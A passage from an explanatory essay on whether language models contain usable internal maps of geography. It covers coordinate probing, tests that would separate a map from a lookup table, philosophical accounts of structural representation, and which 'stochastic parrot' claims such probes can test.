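where $d$ is in kilometres, $\Delta\varphi$ and $\Delta\lambda$ are the differences in latitude and longitude in degrees, and $\bar{\varphi}$ is the average of the two latitudes. The cosine allows for the way lines of longitude draw together towards the poles.

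| Question | Lookup | Model |
|---|---|---|
| What is Rome's latitude? | 42°N | 42°N |
| How far is Madrid from Cairo? | No answer | About 3,370 km |
| In which direction is Rome from Madrid? | No answer | Almost due east |
| How far is Rome from Cairo? | No answer | About 2,160 km |
| If Rome were at 32°N, how far would it be from Cairo? | No answer | About 1,820 km |
| How far would Madrid then be from Cairo? | No answer | Still about 3,370 km |

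A linear probe would score a perfect R² on this lookup. The lookup contains coordinates for every name, including names the researcher left out of the fitting, and a weighted sum can extract them. A system that can answer only the question in the first row could therefore produce a perfect probing result.

Distance questions alone don't separate the two systems either, because someone could add the three distances to the lookup's table. The systems would differ again if Rome moved. Two of the three stored distances would then be wrong, and nothing in the table would show which two. In the model, changing one latitude would update every answer that depends on it. With 39,585 places, moving one would make 39,584 stored distances out of date.

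Revision is therefore the more demanding test. A counterfactual question is slightly more demanding still, because the system has to reason from the imagined position while retaining the real one.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make the same distinction using noughts and crosses. A programmer could easily write a table that lists every sequence of moves and the resulting board. The table would predict the next board perfectly, but they think it unhelpful to say that a program using it has a "model" of the game. They think the heated debates in this area are about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will carry over to cases unlike those tested.

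A real network can fall between the two. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on geometrical questions about 5,075 real cities. The training data identified each city by a code, as in "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", and never gave coordinates. The seven kinds of question included distances, angles and whether two lines cross. A network trained on all seven learned every task, and its leading principal components showed a recognisable map of the world.

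Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and continued training the network on one kind of question involving them, mixed with earlier data and a few examples of the other tasks. If the network had one map for all seven tasks, learning a new city's location through one kind of question should have been enough for the other six. After training on angles, the network could use the new cities to a significant degree in all the tasks, but after training on distances it could use them only for distances.

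The same network therefore integrated new cities into its map in one case and stored something much closer to isolated facts in the other. This shows that a network can have a clear, decodable map and still fail to add a new place to it. It doesn't show what happens inside Llama-2, because these networks are tiny and were trained only on geometry.

### Does longitude wrap round?

Davis also objected that the layout Gurnee and Tegmark decoded treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the two ends meet. Suva in Fiji, at about 178°E, and Apia in Samoa, at about 172°W, are only 10 degrees of longitude apart, but a system that measured east–west distance along that line would put them 350 degrees apart.

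The straight line was the researchers' choice, however, because they fitted the probe to latitude and longitude. To see whether a rounder Earth was available, jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, fitted probes to positions in three dimensions. With $\varphi$ for latitude and $\lambda$ for longitude, and the Earth's radius as the unit of length, these are

$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\lambda, \qquad y = \cos\varphi\sin\lambda, \qquad z = \sin\varphi$$

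These coordinates have no seam at 180° longitude. If both cities were on the equator, Suva would be at about (−1.00, 0.03, 0) and Apia at about (−0.99, −0.14, 0), close together as they should be.

The probes used Gurnee and Tegmark's places and activations from 70% of the way through the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later and much smaller model than the largest Llama-2. Their average error on places they had not been fitted on was 535 miles (about 860 kilometres) in a straight line through the Earth, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

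This answers the objection as Davis put it. The flat layout came from the choice of target, and the activations also support a round one. But because both layouts are linearly decodable, it is harder to tell which, if either, the model uses. A probe can't answer jacob_drori's question of whether models use the globe.

The globe is also consistent with a lookup of facts attached to names. If the activations contained only country labels, a probe could assign each country a point in three dimensions as easily as a point on a flat map. The choice of data strengthens this concern, because jacob_drori removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places after the model failed to name the right country for them. The model could therefore name the country of every remaining place, which is the information such a probe needs. One reader commented that simple statistics of which place names occur together would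 probably give a similar globe.

A better test of wrap-round would use the model's behaviour. One could ask the model how far Suva is from Apia, or which way round is shorter, and compare its accuracy with its accuracy on equally obscure pairs far from the 180° line.

### Dates for sentences, continents without names

Pure lookup needs an entry for each name, so it has difficulty explaining how Gurnee and Tegmark could also date newspaper headlines, which are not names. Their predictions were most accurate when they used the model's activations at the full stop, where the model may hold a summary of the whole sentence.

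A defender of lookup could answer that the model may have seen many of these *New York Times* headlines in training, along with their dates. Headlines also contain clues to their dates, such as the name of a president. A system could look up a typical date for each phrase and average the results. That would combine several entries, so the headlines do rule out the simplest version of the lookup account, in which the model only retrieves a date for a single name. But averaging dates doesn't require the system to work out which of two events came first, or how far apart they were.

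Another experiment used no names. In 2025 a LessWrong user called henry published *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth*, in which he gave language models coordinates from all over the globe and asked whether each point was land or water. For most models he plotted the probabilities of the words "Land" and "Water" as an image, usually with one pixel for every two degrees.

The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, treated the whole planet as land. The 7-billion-parameter model separated rough versions of the Americas and Oceania from Eurasia, and larger models produced recognisable continents. henry argued that if the models had memorised particular places, land should have appeared as spots around big cities, which texts mention most. Instead, the smaller models produced large, smooth ovals.

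Smooth continents are hard to get from a table of names, so the models must also contain some other kind of geographical knowledge, but commenters doubted that it was a map. Training text includes many coordinates, in Wikipedia articles and public databases, and a model that has learned that 15°N, 12°E and 15°N, 14°E are both land can predict that the point between them is too. One of the images contained a cross along the points where latitude and longitude were the same number, so that model was responding partly to the digits.

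Interpolating between known points is a modest form of generalisation, but it is more than a lookup could do. It is unclear whether this ability is related to the positions that probes decode from names. One commenter suggested asking the same models to draw maps and checking whether the errors match those in the decoded positions. A match would suggest that both come from a single store of geographical data.

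### What has changed since 2023

Marcus supported his argument with several claims about what language models could not do, some of which are out of date. His main example was chess. He wrote that the latest systems still regularly made illegal moves, and conjectured that ChatGPT could not reliably count the white bishops left on the board 37 moves into a game. He repeated the complaint about illegal moves in 2025, citing the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who had forced OpenAI's o3 into illegal moves after four and six moves.

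Later that year Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, held a chess tournament for language models. The Spectator called the play woeful but reported that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* later reported a significant improvement from its Gemini 2.5 models to Gemini 3.

*ChessBench* (2026) is a summary of a public leaderboard that Anthropic's Claude wrote in July 2026. The leaderboard scores legality by multiplying the share of a model's moves that are legal by the share of its games with no illegal move. The best score was 0.915, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Neither share can exceed 1, so at least 91.5% of that model's games had no illegal move. The best model therefore rarely made illegal moves, though it still made some. The highest rating of any model was 1149, which is a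 novice's rating. Stronger models have come out since.

The summary attributes the illegal moves to the lack of an adequate internal board, as Marcus does. Its main evidence is that a Claude Opus model's share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73% when it received a list of them. But a player with such a list doesn't need a board to pick a legal move, and Opus still failed 27% of the time, so some of the failures must have another cause. The summary concedes that the model may keep track of the board but make mistakes working out which moves are legal.

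Marcus also wrote that systems built on correlations could not reliably support inferences on novel questions. This is no longer true in general for distances and directions. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) asked 14 language models, without tools, for the distance and compass bearing between pairs of coordinates from around the world. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on both, where the score is 100% minus the average percentage error. There are far too many possible pairs for the model to have memorised the answers.

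GPT-5.1 can therefore do the calculation that the lookup in the three-city example lacked. But the questions supplied the coordinates, so the model didn't have to retrieve them from a name. Models were much worse at linking coordinates to places. When Truong and colleagues gave a position and asked which city was there, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right only 23% of the time. Models often named a more famous city in the right country or region instead. The team concluded that knowledge of places and calculation with coordinates are partly independent abilities. A model could have both and still not apply the calculation to the positions that a probe decodes from names.

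## The view that an internal map counts only if the system uses it

Some researchers think a probing result alone cannot settle whether a model holds a map or a lookup table, because the answer depends on what the decoded coordinates do inside the model. They replace the yes-or-no question with a set of conditions, and a structure in a network can meet only some of them. Li and colleagues, computer scientists at Harvard, wrote their conditions as equations. Philosophers of mind had already worked out similar conditions for animal brains and have recently applied them to language models.

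### Two routes to the same point

The main example from Li and colleagues is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera photographs the living room, a neural network processes the picture, and the result drives the motors:

$$W \xrightarrow{\ \alpha\ } X \xrightarrow{\ f_1\ } Z \xrightarrow{\ f_2\ } Y$$

The observation $\alpha$ turns the world $W$ into the input $X$. The first part of the network, $f_1$, computes the activations $Z$, and the rest, $f_2$, turns those into the output $Y$.

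Nobody could write down the full state of a living room, but a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it is simple. Call this simplified model $M$. One function, $\varphi_1$, leads to it directly from the world, and another, $g$, leads to it from the activations. The activations contain a world model if both routes end at the same point for every state $w$ of the world:

$$\varphi_1(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

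The same scheme fits latitude.

| Part | Robot vacuum cleaner | Latitude |
|---|---|---|
| World, $W$ | The living room | Places, and the people who write about them |
| Observation, $\alpha$ | Taking a picture | Writing a place's name |
| Input, $X$ | The picture | The tokens of the name |
| Activations, $Z$ | The network's internal state | The last token's activation at a middle layer |
| Output, $Y$ | Motor commands | Probabilities for the next token |
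| Simplified model, $M$ | Position on a floor plan | A number from −90 to 90 |
| From world to model, $\varphi_1$ | Marking the robot on the plan | Finding the place in an atlas |
| From activations to model, $g$ | A simple formula | The linear probe |

An atlas puts Lisbon at 38.7°N. If we give the model the city's name, run it as far as the middle layer and apply the probe, we should get about the same latitude. Li and colleagues accept approximate agreement. They think even a probe that is far from perfect can be evidence of more than memorised surface statistics if it does much better than chance, though the network may then be using a mixture of a world model and rules of thumb.

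Both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ have to be simple. If $g$ could be any function, a researcher could apply it to any network and call the result a world model.

The two columns of the table differ in that the vacuum cleaner's position changes as it moves, whereas Lisbon stays where it is and only the place named in the text changes between inputs. A lookup that stores the right coordinates for each place would therefore satisfy the equation.

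### Learned, emergent and causal

Li and colleagues add further conditions because the equation is easy to satisfy. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function gives the same result directly from the input. Otherwise the network may only have passed on information that was already in the input.

Suppose that three numbers fully describe a weather system, and a network receives only hourly temperatures. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens implies that, under mild conditions, seven consecutive readings are enough to reconstruct the whole system, up to a smooth distortion. (For $n$ numbers it takes $2n + 1$ readings.) Finding the full system mirrored in the activations may therefore show only that the network kept the last seven temperatures.

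Whether latitude counts as learned depends on what one treats as the input. If the input is the tokens of a place's name, a linear formula can do little more than give each token a number and add the numbers up. The formula might reflect that "San" is common in California and Latin America, but it would give poor latitudes for most unfamiliar names, so latitude would count as learned.

Li and colleagues consider a different input, counts of how often words occur near one another. These counts already contain a rough linear model of many things, including geography. Li and colleagues cite Gurnee and Tegmark's result as an example and write that more work would be needed to conclude that the geographic model is learned.

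A language model never receives these counts and has to absorb them from text during training, which is learning in the everyday sense. But the remark still matters, because if a weighted sum of word counts gave latitude as accurately as a weighted sum of Llama-2's activations, the model's layers would have added nothing to the geography. The comparison needs care because the lists of counts are so long that some linear formula will fit almost any target. When the lists of counts and activations differ greatly in length, Li and colleagues suggest replacing $f_1$ with a random function of the same size. If a probe then fails to find the world model, the real $f_1$ must be doing something nontrivial.

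An "emergent" world model is one that the output does not force on the network. If people train a network to rate the mood of reviews, nobody should be surprised to find mood in its activations. The formal condition is that no simple function can compute the model from the output. (Li and colleagues don't mean that it appears suddenly during training, which is another common use of the word.)

Latitude seems to pass, because nobody trained Llama-2 to output coordinates. Countries are less clear, because "Portugal" is a likely next word after "Lisbon", and a model needs information about the country to predict it. The training task therefore comes closer to requiring coarse geography than fine geography.

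On a strict reading, even latitude might fail. Llama-2 rescales its last activation and multiplies it by a single matrix to score each of 32,000 tokens, and another linear formula can normally undo that multiplication. So if a probe can decode latitude at the last layer, a linear formula applied to the scores probably can too. This looks more like a problem with what counts as "simple" than a reason to think the task demands latitude.

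The last condition is that the world model must be causal. The strongest form of this condition requires $M$ to determine the entire output. If $M$ were latitude, the language model would predict the same words after "Madrid" as after "Beijing", since both cities lie near 40°N. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find such a complete world model inside ChatGPT.

Their weaker version concerns one aspect of the output. They illustrate it with a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive text when researchers held that neuron at one value and negative text when they held it at another. The neuron affects the tone of the text without determining the next character. For latitude, the aspect could be the answer to "Is this place north of Rome?", and an experiment would shift the decoded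 latitude and check whether the answer changes when it should.

If the answer did not change, the result would be hard to interpret. A transformer can write the same information into the residual stream at several layers and read it at several others, so an effective intervention might have to change every copy. The world model might also be what Li and colleagues call "local", meaning that it affects the output only for some inputs. For example, latitude could affect the output when the text is about travel but not when it is a recipe. They speculate that local world models are the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

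Li and colleagues left out the effects of actions because they wanted a minimal definition that experimenters can test. They think a similar test for internal simulation would be extremely useful but leave it to future work. As a result, a system can meet either their definition or the one from reinforcement learning without meeting the other. A network that predicts the results of actions need not contain a world model in their sense, and a language model could meet all their conditions for latitude without being able to work out anything about a city that had moved.

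### Matches are cheap

The philosophical account starts from structural correspondence, which is a matching of internal states to things in the world under which relations among the states mirror relations among the things. For latitude, it would be

$$p(a_i) > p(a_j) \iff \text{place } i \text{ is farther north than place } j$$

where $a_i$ is the activation for place $i$ and $p$ is the probe's prediction.

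But such matches are everywhere. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that perception reveals only the structure of the outside world. In mathematics, any list of pairs counts as a relation. Any collection of things therefore has every structure that its number of members allows, so someone who learns that it has a particular structure learns almost nothing except how many members it has.

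The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (2013), gives the everyday example of a music class where children and their parents sit in a circle. We could pair each child with an adult at random and call two adults "related" whenever one's paired child sits to the left of the other's. The relation among the adults would match the one among the children perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the adults from it. The match would be informative if someone had named both relations in advance, such as sitting to the left among the children and sitting to the left among the adults, and it still held when each child was paired with their own parent. We could then find out who sits beside an adult by looking only at the children.

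Probing falls between the two. Researchers choose the relation among the places in advance, but they find the relation among the activations by fitting the probe. A linear formula with 8,192 weights could normally reproduce any latitudes for 5,000 places, even random ones. Testing on unseen places protects Gurnee and Tegmark's result from Newman's objection and makes the match nontrivial, because an arbitrary relation would have no reason to hold for those places.

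The ordering of activations may still not match latitude in particular. Places farther from the equator tend to be colder, and texts about them are more likely to mention snow, so over much of the world the same ordering matches latitude, temperature and mentions of snow. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models do represent the world, but they concede that structure alone does not always settle which of several similar networks of things a state refers to. Mamak and Milkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, reach the related conclusion that representational similarity analysis, which compares distances among activations with distances among things, cannot fully characterise a representational mechanism on its own.

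Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) proposes that a structural correspondence helps give internal states their content only if the system uses it. This fits the reason philosophers became interested in such correspondences. Artiga (2024) explains that the concept of structural representation is supposed to answer those who think cognitive science can do without representations, by picking out processes that are hard to explain without them. A correspondence that the system does not use cannot help explain what the system does.

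### Rats, frogs and bees

The best-known candidate for an internal map that an animal uses is in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each "place cell" there is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots excite each other strongly, so their connections mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning, the brain runs through chains of these cells before the rat sets off and picks the shortest chain from the rat's position to the food. If the connections match the real layout, this chain is also the shortest walk; otherwise the rat takes a detour.

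Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Shea in dividing exploitation into two questions. The first is causal sensitivity, or whether later processing responds to the relations among the internal states. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their order by hue may well mirror something in the animal's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to their hue. The second is success relevance, or whether the system does better at its task when those relations match the world more closely. Distances among the states of a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the brain responds to those distances, their match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies.

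Williams discusses causal sensitivity in language models using an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the model added a particular list of numbers to its activation, and its answer changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list during other prompts, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that a model might compute the offset from "France" to "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". The model would then be responding to a relation between two activations, as exploitation requires. But sensitivity to this offset would not show sensitivity to distances between cities, and Williams thinks researchers must test each relation separately.

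A second paper by Shea, *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, helps to specify what to test for latitude. Shea describes three ways for a set of signals to carry information. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards, and similarities among the calls mean nothing. Honeybees waggle more times for more distant nectar, so similar dances stand for similar distances, but no bee compares two dances. On a map, the gap between two points itself represents the distance between two places. Shea calls only this last case a structural representation, and describes the bee dance as "mere organization".

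A language model could use latitude the way bees use the waggle dance, for one place at a time. For example, a higher decoded latitude might make the word "snow" more likely after the name of a northern town. To use latitude as part of a map, the model would have to represent two places at once and respond to the difference between them. Gurnee and Tegmark probed one name at a time, so even if the model uses everything they decoded, it might never compare two places.

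That would still be more than a lookup. A bee that follows the dance will fly the right distance to nectar 400 metres away even if no bee has danced for that distance before, and a small error in the signal causes only a small error in the flight. Organised signals also make calculation easier. If one direction in the activations holds every place's latitude, a later layer can find how much farther north Oslo is than Rome with a single subtraction.

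Shea also describes how a network can lose these advantages. Later layers may divide the space of activations into regions and respond only to which region an activation falls in. If each region corresponded to a country, a probe might find higher latitude values for Scottish towns than for Cornish ones, but the difference would not affect the model's output because both sets of towns are in the United Kingdom. Mallory makes the general point in *Representation in LLMs* that a medium can gain dimensions of variation without gaining operations that use them.

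### Is it the world or the text?

Even a model that responds to the distances among its activations may not be using their match to geography. Marcus argued that the statistics of words already mirror the Earth's layout to some extent, and Williams points out that a model might rely on a match between its activations and these statistics. The activations would then also resemble the Earth's layout, more loosely, as a side effect of resembling the statistics.

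Much the same worry arises in a thought experiment about an octopus that learns English only by listening in on an undersea telegraph cable. Williams doesn't think being limited to text rules out representing the world. A model could predict text better by first inferring facts about the world. For example, if the text so far suggests a writer who is bad at geography, the model might retrieve a country's real capital and then shift its prediction away from it.

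We can't tell which match explains a model's success without knowing what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

Williams settles such cases by looking at how a system came to behave as it does. A frog snaps at small dark flying things because they have usually been nutritious flies, so snapping at a pellet is a failure. Next-token training changes a model's weights according to how much probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so a false sentence that people often write counts as correct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Raters may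 prefer an answer because it is true, so truth helps shape the model. On this argument, probability is the standard of success for a model with only next-token training, but the further training can give a model the task of producing true answers.

The difference applies to models that researchers have probed for geography. Pythia was trained only to predict the next token, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in which jacob_drori found a globe, was also trained on human preferences. If Williams is right, the two models could need different tests even if their layouts were identical.

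This contrast is probably less sharp than it sounds. Raters reward answers they believe, and most would also prefer "Warsaw" in the Polish example. Few of the answers they compare will concern the latitude of towns, so a model must learn most of its geography from next-token training anyway. But developers now often train models on questions with checkable answers, which ties success to the facts more directly than ratings do.

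Goldstein and Levinstein are more permissive. They think that training is enough like natural selection to give a network's states a function, and that language models also meet the informational, causal and structural conditions that philosophers have proposed. But exploitation requires a single correspondence to meet all the conditions, and their evidence for different conditions comes from different cases. For causal effects they rely on networks that play Othello and on facts about grammar, and for structure they rely mainly on colours and compass directions. For location they cite the probing results, which provide no evidence about causal effects.

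The work on colour shows what stronger evidence can look like. Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples of colour names with their numerical codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. Yetman (2025) reports in *Representation in large language models* that the right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the codes were scrambled. When Patel and Pavlick instead rotated the whole colour space, which made every code wrong but preserved the relations among the colours, the score was 36%. Memorised pairs of names and codes could not have helped with the rotated colours, so the model must have relied on relations. The experiment doesn't show whether those relations came from colours or from the way people write about colours.

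### An experiment to separate them

Williams proposes a causal intervention to decide between the two explanations. Researchers would adjust the activations at one layer to match the real world more closely, separately adjust them to match word statistics more closely, and compare how much each change improves the model's performance. If the model uses the match to the world, there should be a layer where tightening that match helps more than tightening the match to word statistics. Loosening the match to the world should also do more harm.

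The experiment needs cases where the facts about places differ from what word co-occurrence would suggest. Williams uses capitals as examples, because "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Distances offer similar cases. Perth is about 3,000 kilometres from Jakarta and 3,300 from Sydney, but texts about Perth surely mention Sydney more. An adjustment based on distance would move Perth's activation slightly nearer to Jakarta's, and one based on co-occurrence would move it nearer to Sydney's.

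The measure of success has to suit the model. For a model trained only to predict the next token, it would be the probability the model gives to the words people actually write. For a model also trained on human feedback, it would be the truth of its answers. Williams criticises the interventions by Chen and colleagues for scoring models trained only on prediction against the true answers, and for altering only how well the internal map matches the world.

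Nobody has yet run the experiment on coordinates as Williams describes it, and its results would be hard to interpret. There are many ways to count how often words appear together, depending on how close they must be and how much weight rare words get. Real geography might do better than one set of counts but not another. The two adjustments would also have to be the same size and leave the rest of the activation unchanged before anyone could compare their effects.

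### Errors that make sense

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* offers three criteria closer to what laboratories already do. A pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Linear probes address the first criterion, and interventions can test the other two.

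Unlike the other two, the possibility of misrepresentation helps explain a system's mistakes. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If the model had represented "waltzes" as a verb, that would explain the mistake, and correcting the representation should correct the judgement. Ernest Davis's test of the displaced city relies on the same idea, since a wrong position should lead to a matching error in distance.

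Harding lets the researcher choose the task. Williams objects that the task should come from the system's own history, since otherwise a researcher could choose one that makes the representation seem to be about the world.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, set a stricter standard, defining a world model as an abstraction that keeps the causal structure of what it represents. A later version of their definition, quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, requires "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of things, relations and processes. They distinguish this from "instrumental knowledge", the ability to do well at tasks by working out what kind of task the text sets. A model of how objects balance should not depend on which words name the shapes, but GPT-4's answers did in 2023. In all ten trials, it correctly answered that it is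 easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball, but it was wrong in eight trials out of ten when the question was about a sphere and a cube.

Yildirim and Paul expect language models to have only partial world models, because detailed ones take a lot of computation and most tasks don't need them. If that is right, a language model's map should be most detailed where precision helps it predict its training text, and elsewhere it may only distinguish one country from another.

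### Too strict or too lax?

A system can meet the requirement of use even if it rarely uses its map, because the requirement concerns how the system would respond if the occasion arose. A fire-escape plan is still a plan of the building on days when nobody uses it. Li and colleagues' local world models allow for a map that affects only a few kinds of text.

On this view, a layout that the model never uses is not a map. If no input makes later layers respond to it, researchers could scramble it without changing the model's output, even though they could use the intact layout to navigate themselves. Extra training might connect the layout to the model's answers, and the same activations would then count as a map without having changed. This would be strange if being a map depended only on the activations themselves, but on this view it depends on what they do, just as a brick becomes a doorstop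 when someone uses it to hold a door open.

Yetman makes a better case that the view is too strict, at least when it ties representation to success. Someone who follows a map of Toronto with the compass rose reversed will get lost every time, but still has a map. Yetman therefore requires only that the representation enable robust behaviour related to what it represents, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. Llama-2 had trouble with basic questions about spatial relations, but it might still have a good layout and a poor procedure for using it. In that case, checking only for correct answers would miss the layout, but checking for consistent errors could reveal it.

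Yetman also thinks that tying a representation to one task, as Harding does, means the representation explains too little. A map of Toronto helps its owner get between any two points in the city. If changing the decoded latitude affected only the answers to one form of question, the model might have learned a shortcut for that form of question. If the latitude is part of a map, the same change should also affect what the model writes about distances, directions and the length of a summer day.

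The opposite danger is counting any causal effect as use. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who warned that researchers were starting to call anything a representation if it was causally relevant to processing. Ramsey considered this "an utterly vacuous outlook". A large enough change in any direction will disturb a network's output, so a wrong answer after such a change may show only that the researcher has damaged the model.

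The effects of an intervention must therefore match what the activation supposedly represents. Rome is at 42°N and Cairo at 30°N. If an intervention raises either city's decoded latitude by 10 degrees, the model should place Rome between Paris (49°N) and Oslo (60°N) but still place Cairo south of Paris. If it raises the latitude by 20 degrees, the model should place Rome north of Oslo and Cairo just north of Paris. Changes of the same size in random directions should not produce this pattern. A model that only wrote "snow" more often after northern names could satisfy Li and colleagues' weaker causal condition but would fail this test because the right answer depends on the positions of both cities being compared.

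## Which stochastic-parrot claims a probe can test

Tegmark took the probing results to show that language models are not "mere stochastic parrots". Whether he was right depends on what a stochastic parrot lacks, and the critics who coined the term named several things.

The term "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Most of that paper is about harms, such as the prejudices that models absorb from web text. According to the passage about parrots, people find meaning in a model's writing because they habitually guess at a writer's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no writer. On this account, a language model is only "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine. The passage also claims that the model's text is not grounded in any intention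 to communicate, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind.

The stochastic-parrot view mixes at least three claims. The first is that the model only recombines sequences it has seen. The second is that its predictions don't rely on any abstract structure, such as a map. The third is that its words refer to nothing and express no intention.

To see how a coordinate probe bears on each claim, we can assume the best case for its defenders. Suppose a model's activations contain an accurate layout of the world's towns, the model learned this layout from text alone, and its later layers use the layout to answer questions about distance and direction.

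### Stitching sequences together

The claim about stitching fits older language models well. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, usually five or fewer, using counts of word sequences from its training text.

A model's behaviour provides better evidence than a probe does against calling newer models stochastic parrots. After training on distances between invented locations, a small Qwen model gave accurate distances for pairs missing from its training text. Stitching together familiar sequences could produce a number in the right format but would not make the number correct. A coordinate probe is less decisive, because the model has seen "Lisbon" many times and word counts alone contain some geographic information.

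On a looser reading, "probabilistic information" about how words combine includes anything that helps to predict the next word. An internal map of the world would be a compact way to store such information, because it makes "Spain" a likelier ending than "Norway" for "Portugal shares a border with". Every next-word predictor would then count as a stitcher, even one with a perfect map, and no experiment could show otherwise.

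Models also reproduce text from their training data. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cite a study that extracted personal information from a model's training data and found larger models more vulnerable to this. A model with an internal map might still repeat a memorized distance from London to Paris, so finding the map would not show where any particular answer came from.

### Structure behind the predictions

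We have granted that the model has a map. This contradicts the claim that nothing a model writes is grounded in any model of the world, because one counterexample refutes a claim that general. The map would not show that the model also represents how objects fall or what its reader believes, which would need separate probes.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues support their denial by pointing out that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine cannot do so. This is a reason to doubt that a model has intentions or a representation of its reader, but a poor reason to doubt that it represents towns by latitude, since that requires no listener.

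The theory behind the passage comes from an earlier paper, which allows for more internal structure. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. But they accept evidence from probes that text-trained models learn a good deal of grammar. They also accept that a model's internal states capture similarities in meaning, and they conclude that models learn "some reflection of meaning". A layout of cities could be another such reflection, so someone could accept all of Gurnee and Tegmark's measurements and still agree with Bender and Koller.

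"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" bases its doubts about deeper structure in language models partly on experiments with BERT, a Google model from 2018. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments until Niven and Kao added negated versions of the examples, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer. Its score then fell to chance. These results show that a model can pass a test by using a shortcut, but not that a newer model has no structure to use on other tasks.

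"Model of the world" may also have a narrower meaning here. In linguistics, a model can be something you check a sentence against to see whether it is true, and Bender and Koller use the phrase this way. If the stochastic-parrots paper does too, a layout of towns counts only if the system can check "Oslo is north of Rome" against it. The map we have granted would meet this condition, but the published probing results alone don't show that a language model meets it, because they don't show that the language model uses what the probe decodes.

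Goldstein and Levinstein also use the parrot label for the argument that models do not represent the world because their training only teaches them to predict the next word. A map learned through next-word training would refute this argument too.

### Reference and intent

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. Each member of $M$ pairs an expression with an intent it can serve, and understanding is the step from the expression to the intent. A coordinate probe concerns a different relation, which pairs names with positions. Someone who says "Lisbon is lovely in March" may be proposing a holiday, and the city's latitude doesn't reveal that.

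In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and cannot visit or observe the islands, but it is so good at finding statistical patterns that it learns to predict one islander's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

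The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages used to get that reply. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the cable. Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with the same emergency, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

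Later models made that prediction look wrong. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out that language models often gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult, and therefore retold the story so that the islanders might never notice the octopus. Many people will still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing, but their intuition no longer depends on it making a mistake. As a result, no test of a model's answers can count for or against the intuition.

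The map we have granted also weakens a step in Bender and Koller's original argument. They reasoned that an octopus that didn't understand meaning would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people always have new things to say. But a system with stored coordinates and a rule for distance can answer hundreds of millions of new distance questions without memorising the answers or grasping what people intend.

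Their argument was limited to systems trained only to predict text. They allowed that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from richer data, such as reading-comprehension exercises that mark how a question relates to its answer. The argument covers Pythia as Gurnee and Tegmark probed it, but it doesn't straightforwardly cover a chatbot also trained on people's ratings of its answers.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues distinguish intent from merely steering output towards a topic or style. Their test is whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This is a question about responsibility, so probing the activations could not answer it.

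### Can the shape of a map fix what it is about?

Reference might be easier than intent to learn from text. Suppose the islanders often mention the distance and direction from the cove to the spring, and the octopus works out an accurate chart. If it could later see the islands from above, it could match the shape of the chart to the land and find out which place "the cove" refers to.

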